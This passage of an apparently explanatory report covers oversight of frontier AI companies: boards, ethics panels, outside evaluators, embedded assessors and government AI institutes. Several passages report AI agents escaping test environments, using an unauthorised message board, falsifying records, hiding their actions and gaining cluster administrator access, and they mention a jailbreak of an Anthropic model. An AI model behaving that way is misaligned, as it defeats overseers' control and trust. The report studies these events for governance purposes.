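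Christiano and Kolter are also the only two of the foundation's 11 directors who do not sit on the for-profit company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a web page by critics of OpenAI's restructuring. The other nine have duties to investors as well as to the foundation's mission. The critics think Christiano's appointment was the bare minimum, since an agreement with California's attorney general required the foundation to add one director from outside the company's board within a year.

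The same agreement requires the foundation to staff and fund its safety committee properly. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that monitors the restructuring, has questioned how much a handful of part-time directors can do. Its September update argued that the restructuring had left the non-profit in control of decisions like the one OpenAI made on July 7, to resume training and testing after a partial repair (Not For Private Gain, 2026). Expertise would have helped directors with that decision only if someone had told them about it in time.

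### Ethics boards and hired advisers

An ethics board is a panel, usually of outsiders, that advises a company on whether its plans are acceptable. Its members don't depend on the company for their careers, so they have less incentive to please it, but they rely on what the company chooses to show them and can rarely block its plans.

In 2019 Google dissolved an outside council on AI ethics little more than a week after announcing it, because thousands of employees objected to one of the members. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, had a more established ethics board. In 2022 most of its members voted against letting police test drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later, after a school shooting in Texas, Axon announced plans to develop such drones for schools anyway. Nine members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

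Axon's ethics board had access and understood the proposal well enough to vote on it, but the company could ignore the vote. The board's members got their way, at least for a time, in a very public dispute. A panel at an AI company would have more influence from the start if its advice went to the directors as well as management, and management had to explain in writing why it rejected any of that advice.

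Directors can also hire their own advisers. American law requires listed companies to let their audit committees hire independent advisers at the company's expense. An AI company could give its safety committee the same right, and the committee might hire two or three specialists to read and explain test records. These advisers would mainly help directors understand what they are told. They would have a reason to be frank with the directors who hired them, but they would need a written right to see the records, or they would spend their time interpreting management's summaries.

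Hiring such advisers costs very little compared with training a frontier model. The bigger drawback is probably security, since more people would see sensitive results. There is little direct evidence on whether such advisers improve decisions about AI. WilmerHale's review for OpenAI's new board shows that hired advisers can see a great deal, but the review began only after the crisis was over.

### Meeting staff below executive level

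The easiest remedy is for directors to talk to the people who run the tests. In the earlier four-layer example, a director who heard from the researcher directly would learn of the problem 80% of the time instead of 41%. The researcher could also describe doubts that a summary would leave out.

Employees take less risk in talking to directors when the directors ask for the meeting. Leopold Aschenbrenner says he got an official warning for sending OpenAI's board a memo, and many employees believe they should never go over their boss's head. When a director invites them to talk, answering is part of their job. The New York Stock Exchange already requires the audit committees of listed companies to meet separately with the internal auditors, so nobody has to request a meeting and risk looking disloyal.

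Managers shouldn't choose whom the directors meet, but choosing at random doesn't work very well either. Suppose three of 60 researchers know about a problem. A director who meets ten researchers at random has only a 43% chance of meeting at least one who knows, and even that researcher might not mention it. Directors would do better to ask to meet the staff who handled recent alerts. At OpenAI, that could have led a director to the people who found the message board in June.

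A non-specialist might miss what matters in such a conversation, and a tester with a grievance might exaggerate, so an expert director or adviser should come along. Some managers will resent the meetings, with good reason if the directors act on what they heard without asking for the managers' side.

### Outside evaluators

Third-party evaluators can give a board information that the company's managers did not select, but they can examine only what the company allows. The terms have often been restrictive. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI's researchers tested whether a malicious user could retrain it to become dangerous. METR (2025) reviewed their methods under a non-disclosure agreement and within an intentionally narrow scope. Its 17 recommendations went to OpenAI's researchers and Safety Advisory Group.

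For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI agents internally and how fast their models were improving. A "rogue deployment" is a group of agents running on their own without people knowing. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the main finding was that the four developers' internal agents could plausibly have started a very small one, and might have had a motive to do so. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* says the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments and attempts to hide what they had done.

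METR's report on four companies, published in May, gives directors a way to tell whether a problem is unusual, which they can't get from their own management. That month, OpenAI staff first saw agents using an unauthorised message board. A director who had read the report and asked whether anything similar was happening at OpenAI might have uncovered this, or might have got a confident "no" from executives who hadn't heard about it.

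METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack examined one company in more depth. Two METR staff and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's premises for six days between late July and mid-August 2026. Only one visit was planned at first, and OpenAI gave the investigators about 285 transcripts for it. After they raised questions about the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, and on the last visit they received a much fuller set of 1,196 transcripts. Wijk and colleagues write that each return visit substantially deepened their understanding of the attack, so a two-day investigation would have produced a noticeably worse report.

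The investigators took no payment, although they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. Wijk and colleagues explain that their agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the company's own investigation and planned repairs. A board would most want a second opinion on these subjects, because they concern how well management did its job.

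A week before its first invitation took effect, OpenAI had only promised to work with METR. In the meantime, METR published a list of what a thorough investigation would need, which The Decoder summarised. The table compares that list with what the investigators had.

| What METR thinks a thorough investigation needs | What the investigators had in August |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI had deactivated |
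| Complete transcripts, or the test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them missing a small amount of activity |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for similar incidents | None, because the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |
| Weeks or months | Six days on site |

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, while the private report to the company contained more than 100. The investigators said that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions.

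The investigators called the exercise an "excellent precedent" and praised OpenAI for sharing so much during a busy period. METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and the investigators acknowledged in a footnote that they worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They write that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions.

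Critics were less satisfied. In a September 9 letter, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) accused OpenAI of taking steps to "limit independent accountability" and asked whether it had restricted the information that METR and Redwood received. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* pointed out that the investigation did not cover what agents did after they gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters between July 13 and 19. But it also noted that OpenAI had let the researchers in voluntarily.

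Both the praise and the criticism seem fair. The investigators learned a great deal about the agents, including that the agents had falsified records, and the public would know much less without the investigators' work. But the terms left OpenAI's directors without an independent account of how OpenAI's managers had handled the warnings.

An evaluator who takes no payment from a company still has a reason to go easy on it if they need to be invited back. An experiment with pollution auditors suggests how much such incentives can matter. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues worked with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some plants chose and paid their own auditors, as was normal, and those auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For the other plants, the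 researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants they audited then polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. A second inspector can also measure the same chimney, but there is no agreed way to measure how dangerous an AI model is. Even so, a board that wants a frank evaluation should choose the evaluator itself and promise that a critical report won't affect whether the evaluator is hired again.

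### The promise of employee-like access

On September 12, 2026, Sam Altman promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes this as a response to a similar pledge by Anthropic. An employee can join internal discussions, ask colleagues what worries them and notice things that nobody thought to put in a report, so such access could have helped with several of the problems in August.

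Outside experts soon set out conditions in a letter, backed by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, that listed what both companies would have to offer, The News International reported that week in *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). On September 22 OpenAI published four areas it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. One principle gave the company time to fix problems before the assessors published them, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Delaying publication is reasonable for security flaws, which attackers could exploit before they are fixed, but that gives the company no reason to delay telling its directors.

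In November OpenAI announced its first agreements, with four organisations (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* gives the list):

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run.
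- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs.

Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thought it looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which is some evidence of independence, but a board should be cautious about relying on an evaluator that its management has considered buying.

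Assessors have much less access than employees do. They can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale. She says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that interviews help evaluators find their blind spots. Slack messages could be just as important for detecting upward filtering, since a casual message between colleagues may be the only record of a sighting like the one in May.

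If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. These rules protect secrets and keep rumours out of the reports. But they would discourage an employee who was afraid of managers from talking to Apollo, particularly after OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October.

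One of the three, Tomek Korbak, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. Mowshowitz agreed that the pilot fell short of the promise, but was glad that OpenAI was running it voluntarily and had picked credible partners. OpenAI told NPR that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors could ask to speak to more employees, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

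Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and must also approve the staff Transluce sends. Two terms of the agreement may matter more to directors than access to Slack. The complete, unredacted findings will go to the board's Safety and Security Committee, and Transluce can raise a dispute directly with the committee if it can't be settled with management.

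Management therefore can't shorten or soften the findings before directors read them. This is especially useful for models that OpenAI uses only internally, because Transluce can't publish anything about them and the committee may learn of problems that the public never hears about. But management still decides which records Transluce can see, and Kolter and his colleagues will have to find time to read the report. Transluce's staff were due to start in early December, so nobody yet knows how well this will work.

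METR's investigation of Anthropic's research, published in November, prompted calls for new regulation. That month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei proposed legally requiring frontier labs to host evaluators. A legal right of entry would remove the fear METR's investigators described, because a company couldn't respond to a critical report by not inviting evaluators back.

A law would still have to settle who chooses the evaluators. Assigning them at random, as in Gujarat, would stop companies from picking the friendliest, but it would require a large pool of qualified organisations with no ties to the companies. At present the same few evaluators keep appearing. METR has worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and it grew out of a research organisation that Christiano founded.

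## How can a government get technical advice of its own?

A minister who relies on evaluators invited by AI companies sees only what those companies agreed to show the evaluators. Governments have tried four ways to get advice of their own. Some run an *AI security institute*, a government body whose technical staff test advanced models and advise ministers. Others have set up an expert office for the legislature, attached a panel of scientists to a regulator, or commissioned a shared assessment with other countries.

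| Body | Status | Staff and money | Access to unreleased models | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Testing and publishing | More than 100 technical staff; about $80 million a year | Yes, if companies agree | Science department, and sometimes the prime minister directly |
| US center, now called CAISSI | No permanent head; has stopped publishing | Small staff; $10 million a year | Yes, if companies agree | Commerce Department, and informally the White House |
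| US Office of Technology Assessment | Closed in 1995 | About 140 permanent staff; about $22 million a year | Closed before such models existed | Twelve members of Congress |
| Technology team at the US Government Accountability Office | Working since 2019 | More than 100 staff; a share of the office's $800 million or so | No | Congress |
| EU scientific panel | Set up under the AI Act | Up to 60 part-time experts | Only through the European Commission | The Commission's AI Office |
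| International AI Safety Report | Second edition published in February 2026 | More than 100 experts; secretariat at the UK institute | No | The governments that back it |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Members appointed in February 2026 | 40 part-time experts | No | UN General Assembly |

### Britain's letter to the prime minister

On November 29, 2026, the directors of Britain's institute warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", and that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham quoted their conclusion to a committee of MPs the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control,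 calls for global action* (2026). He included the words "though remain highly uncertain", the kind of qualification that officials dropped when they cited the Southwood report on BSE.

Burnham was firmer in his written statement, describing the world as "approaching a dangerous tipping point" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). But he also had the letter published, so anyone can compare his version with the original.

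It is harder to tell whether the letter changed a decision. Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to seek an international agreement on AI safety when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He had also spoken to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis the day before the letter's date. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) shows that his government had already promised the institute an extra £120 million in October. He may have planned much of this anyway and asked for a letter to support it. Even so, he could compare what the executives told him with the opinion of people who test their models and don't work for them.

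The institute got this close to the prime minister partly because Jade Leung was, until the end of September, both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, so she could pass on a finding directly. But her work as adviser also covered economic growth, and the AI minister credited her with setting up "AI Growth Zones" across the country (Cabinet Office, 2026, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*). She therefore faced the same conflict between safety and investment as the science department. There is no evidence that the conflict influenced any of the institute's findings, but it would be hard for a minister to tell if it had.

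The institute is a directorate of the science department and has no legal independence. Ministers can change its budget and what it works on. In February 2025 they renamed it, replacing "Safety" with "Security", and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

### The American center

The US center started in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its budget is about an eighth of the British institute's, although most of the leading developers are American, as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) points out.

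The center has also struggled to keep a leader. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired them within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In the autumn the administration asked officials at the center to report informally to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director.

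Critics worried that the White House might alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Others thought moving closer to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen. The move removes at least one handover between a tester and the president, but it also makes the officials answer to people who have already taken a public position on how much regulation AI needs.

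The administration can stop the center from publishing more easily than it can change the center's judgment of a model. In June 2026 it reportedly told the center to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. When a body publishes every test, people can reasonably worry if a report on a new model doesn't appear. Once it publishes nothing, the lack of a report no longer helps them tell a dangerous model from a safe one, as Dye's theory predicts.

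### Two models shut down for 18 days

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department, which houses the center, imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5. Anthropic had to take both offline almost overnight, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026). The order is a good test of in-house advice because officials had to judge a technical claim quickly.

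The claim was that someone had found a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Three days earlier Xander Davies, who leads the British institute's team of simulated attackers, had written on X that his team had jailbroken Fable 5 within a few hours. After two more days the team could sometimes make the model carry out several steps of an attack. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that this was believed to have prompted the order. Anthropic later gave a different source, a report by Amazon researchers (MLex, 2026, *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5*).

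If Anthropic is right, the government acted on evidence from Amazon, which has several interests in the outcome. Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic, sells access to its models and builds competing ones. An official couldn't tell from these interests whether Amazon was more likely to favor Anthropic or work against it. Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

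The two sides also disagreed about how bad the jailbreak was. Anthropic called the order a "misunderstanding" and said officials had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow weakness. Fox Business reported that the method gave access to the full hacking abilities of the stronger model. When the controls ended, Anthropic acknowledged that there was no agreed scale for settling the question (Constellation Research, *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). Officials had a comprehension gap because they knew that a jailbreak existed but needed someone to judge its severity.

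The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic promised to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that "we" had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The center may have done the analysis, but its role isn't public. Keeping the models shut down on verbal evidence was defensible for a few days but is harder to defend for 18, since the British team found and extended its own jailbreak in about three days. Some of the 18 days may have been spent on repairs or bargaining.

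### Access by permission

Neither institute can force a company to hand over a model. The companies usually cooperate, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* describes the British institute as testing the most powerful models before release. But in 2025 Google gave the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it, when testing could still help with repairs but was too late to inform the decision to release.

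An institute that needs an invitation has a reason to be tactful, as METR's investigators admitted about their own work. But Davies told the public bluntly that his team had beaten Anthropic's safeguards in hours. He could do so partly because companies benefit from the arrangement, since expert attackers find flaws for them for free. He also showed that a tester can disclose how serious a jailbreak is and how long it took without revealing the method, so the need to keep methods secret is a poor reason to publish nothing.

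A government could demand access by law, or threaten companies that refuse. Since June every American developer has known that the Commerce Department can take a model off the market at short notice. This gives companies a strong reason to let the center's testers in, but also a reason not to volunteer a doubtful result that might frighten an official. Legal powers therefore get officials more documents but may make companies less frank in conversation.

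Gifts are another complication. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in credits for their models to a new British laboratory on AI and biosecurity, which is separate from the institute. The government is putting in £100 million. Credits cost a company less than their face value, but scientists who depend on them may find it awkward to publish something damaging about either donor.

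In the United States, outsiders also can't check the rules for testing. The administration declined to release key documents on its voluntary testing framework, despite a September agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 so that lawmakers would not have to rely on the president's experts. Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, oversaw it. Over two decades, it wrote about 750 reports in response to committees' questions. Its final budget of $22 million would be worth more than $45 million today, over four times what the US center gets.

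Its advice sometimes helped change the law. In 1983 OTA concluded that there was little scientific evidence for using lie detectors to screen employees, and five years later Congress banned most private employers from using them. The report was only part of the reason, since trade unions and civil liberties groups had wanted a ban for years, but it gave lawmakers an answer to employers who insisted that the machines worked.

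OTA had less success with missile defence. In 1984 it published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter on President Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles from space. Carter thought the chance of a near-perfect defence was so remote that it "should not serve as the basis of public expectation or national policy". Pentagon officials wanted the paper withdrawn, but OTA refused. Congress kept spending billions on the programme, and many Republicans came to regard the office as hostile.

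In the 1994 elections Republicans won both houses of Congress for the first time in 40 years. They had promised to cut Congress's own spending, and in 1995 they stopped funding OTA. This saved about 1% of the legislature's budget.

Politicians' dislike of OTA does not fully explain its closure. OTA survived for a decade after the argument over missile defence, including years when Republicans held the presidency and the Senate. Other explanations are that its studies often took more than a year, with some arriving too late for a vote, and that it mainly served committees, so most members had little to do with it. Congress was also making cuts elsewhere, including about a quarter of the budget of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending.

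Bruce Bimber argued in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) that OTA stayed neutral because it had to please committee chairs from both parties. Neutrality kept its reports balanced, but also meant that few politicians felt it was their job to defend the office. GAO survived because far more people used it. Its wide use still seems to protect it. In 2025 a House committee proposed cutting GAO's budget nearly in half, but Congress left it roughly unchanged.

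Two decades of respected work did not save the office when its opponents took over, because it had too few users. The quality of its advice mattered less than who relied on it, though a single closure can't establish a rule.

The US Government Accountability Office has done some of the former Office of Technology Assessment's work since 2019, when it expanded its technology team. The team writes shorter assessments than the older office did and is protected by its large parent organisation, but it has no special right to see a company's unreleased models. It usually lists policy options without recommending one, so its effect on any particular decision is hard to trace.

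Congress never repealed the law that created OTA; it simply stopped funding the office. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill, approved by a House committee in June 2026, that would put the US center into law and authorise funding. That would make the center harder to abolish by order, but a later Congress could still refuse to fund it, as happened with OTA. The center also apparently stopped publishing because somebody told it to, without the public vote that closing OTA required.

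### Panels and international reports

The EU's scientific panel is a compromise between a testing body and a committee. Its members, who must be independent of AI developers, advise the Commission's AI Office and can send it a formal alert if they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a serious risk across the EU. The panel has no laboratory, but it can ask the Commission to demand information from a company, and the Commission can appoint panel members to evaluate a model. Institutes that rely on companies' voluntary cooperation have no comparable powers to draw on. The Commission has had these enforcement powers only since August 2026, and no public case yet shows whether it would act on an inconvenient alert.

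International assessments are slower and further from the models. The *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, draws on experts nominated by about 30 countries. The first edition went to governments before a summit in Paris in February 2025. The summit's declaration contained little about the dangers the report described, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration for other reasons. The report contains no recommendations that ministers could have rejected, but it is hard to find any sign that it changed the declaration.

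Bengio's team finished writing that edition in early December 2024. Two weeks later OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, that were well above what the text described, and Bengio had to add a note before publication in January. If the length of task that models can manage doubles every five months, a report published two months after its text is final understates that length by a factor of 1.3 (2^(2/5)). By the time the next edition replaces it a year later, the factor is about 7 (2^(14/5)). The team has since added shorter updates between editions.

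Most governments have no testers, so even a slow report can help a minister in a small country learn which claims specialists accept and which they dispute. The report is also harder to dismiss as one country's propaganda because 30 countries have nominated its advisers. It remains useful only if governments stay involved, and the United States did not back the second edition.

The UN panel has an even wider membership but the same problem. The General Assembly approved its 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States, home to most of the companies the panel will study, voted against. The panel's reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing any. It is too new for anyone to point to a decision it has changed.

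### Hiring from the companies

Few places train people who can break a frontier model, so a government that wants such people has to recruit from those places. Leung came to the British institute from OpenAI, and the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI researcher, headed AI safety at the US institute before he joined the board of OpenAI's foundation.

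Governments struggle to keep technical staff because of pay. The British institute has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000, which is generous for the civil service but a fraction of what a leading developer offers. Some staff will therefore expect to work later for a company they are now testing.

Research on other regulators suggests that the effect of a possible private-sector job on officials' work depends on what the next employer values. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues, 2015) found that lawyers at the financial regulator who left for private law firms had mostly been tougher than their colleagues, perhaps because tough cases showed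 off their skill.

An AI tester is probably more like the lawyers, because finding an impressive jailbreak is a good way to get a job at the company that built the model. An official who advises a minister on whether to restrict that company may be more like the patent examiners. A one- or two-year ban on joining AI companies would make more sense for the adviser than for the tester, whose knowledge would be out of date by the end of it.

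### Capture, false assurance and politics in disguise

People who distrust these bodies worry first about capture, by the industry or by the government of the day. The British institute depends on companies for access and on ministers for money, and the US center now depends on the White House as well. Defenders can reply that ministers would be worse off without an institute, because they hear from industry far more than from anyone else. An adviser who leans slightly towards the companies is still useful if the only alternative is the companies themselves. This defense depends on the minister being able to tell which way the adviser leans, which is much easier if the advice is public.

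False assurance is a bigger danger when testers find nothing wrong. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious weakness, and that an institute with a few days' access would find it 60% of the time. Out of 100 such models, 80 would have no weakness and 8 would have one that the testers missed. A model in which they find nothing therefore still has about a 9% chance (8 in 88) of having a serious weakness. A minister who hears that government experts have tested the model may treat the remaining risk as zero, and the company may advertise the test.

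The British institute has always said that it doesn't certify models as safe, and its letter to Burnham was not at all reassuring. Lutnick's statement that the government had worked to "approve" Fable 5 is more worrying, because a reader could easily mistake the end of an export restriction for a finding that the model is safe. Publishing how long the testers had and what they were not allowed to try would make this mistake less likely.

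The last objection is that experts end up making political choices. A tester can estimate that a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster, but can't test whether the public should accept that risk. Burnham wants the institute to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, and any useful standard will contain a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. If that judgement appears only as a number in a technical annex, voters may never learn that anyone made it.

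OTA, GAO and the international reports have tried to stay out of politics by describing options and leaving the choice to politicians. This rule is sensible, but it doesn't remove politics altogether, because somebody still decides which options to list. Carter broke the rule in 1984 by telling Congress that the prospect of a near-perfect missile defence should not guide national policy. He was right about the technology, as nobody has built such a defence in the four decades since. But his wording let opponents treat a finding about physics as an attack on the president.
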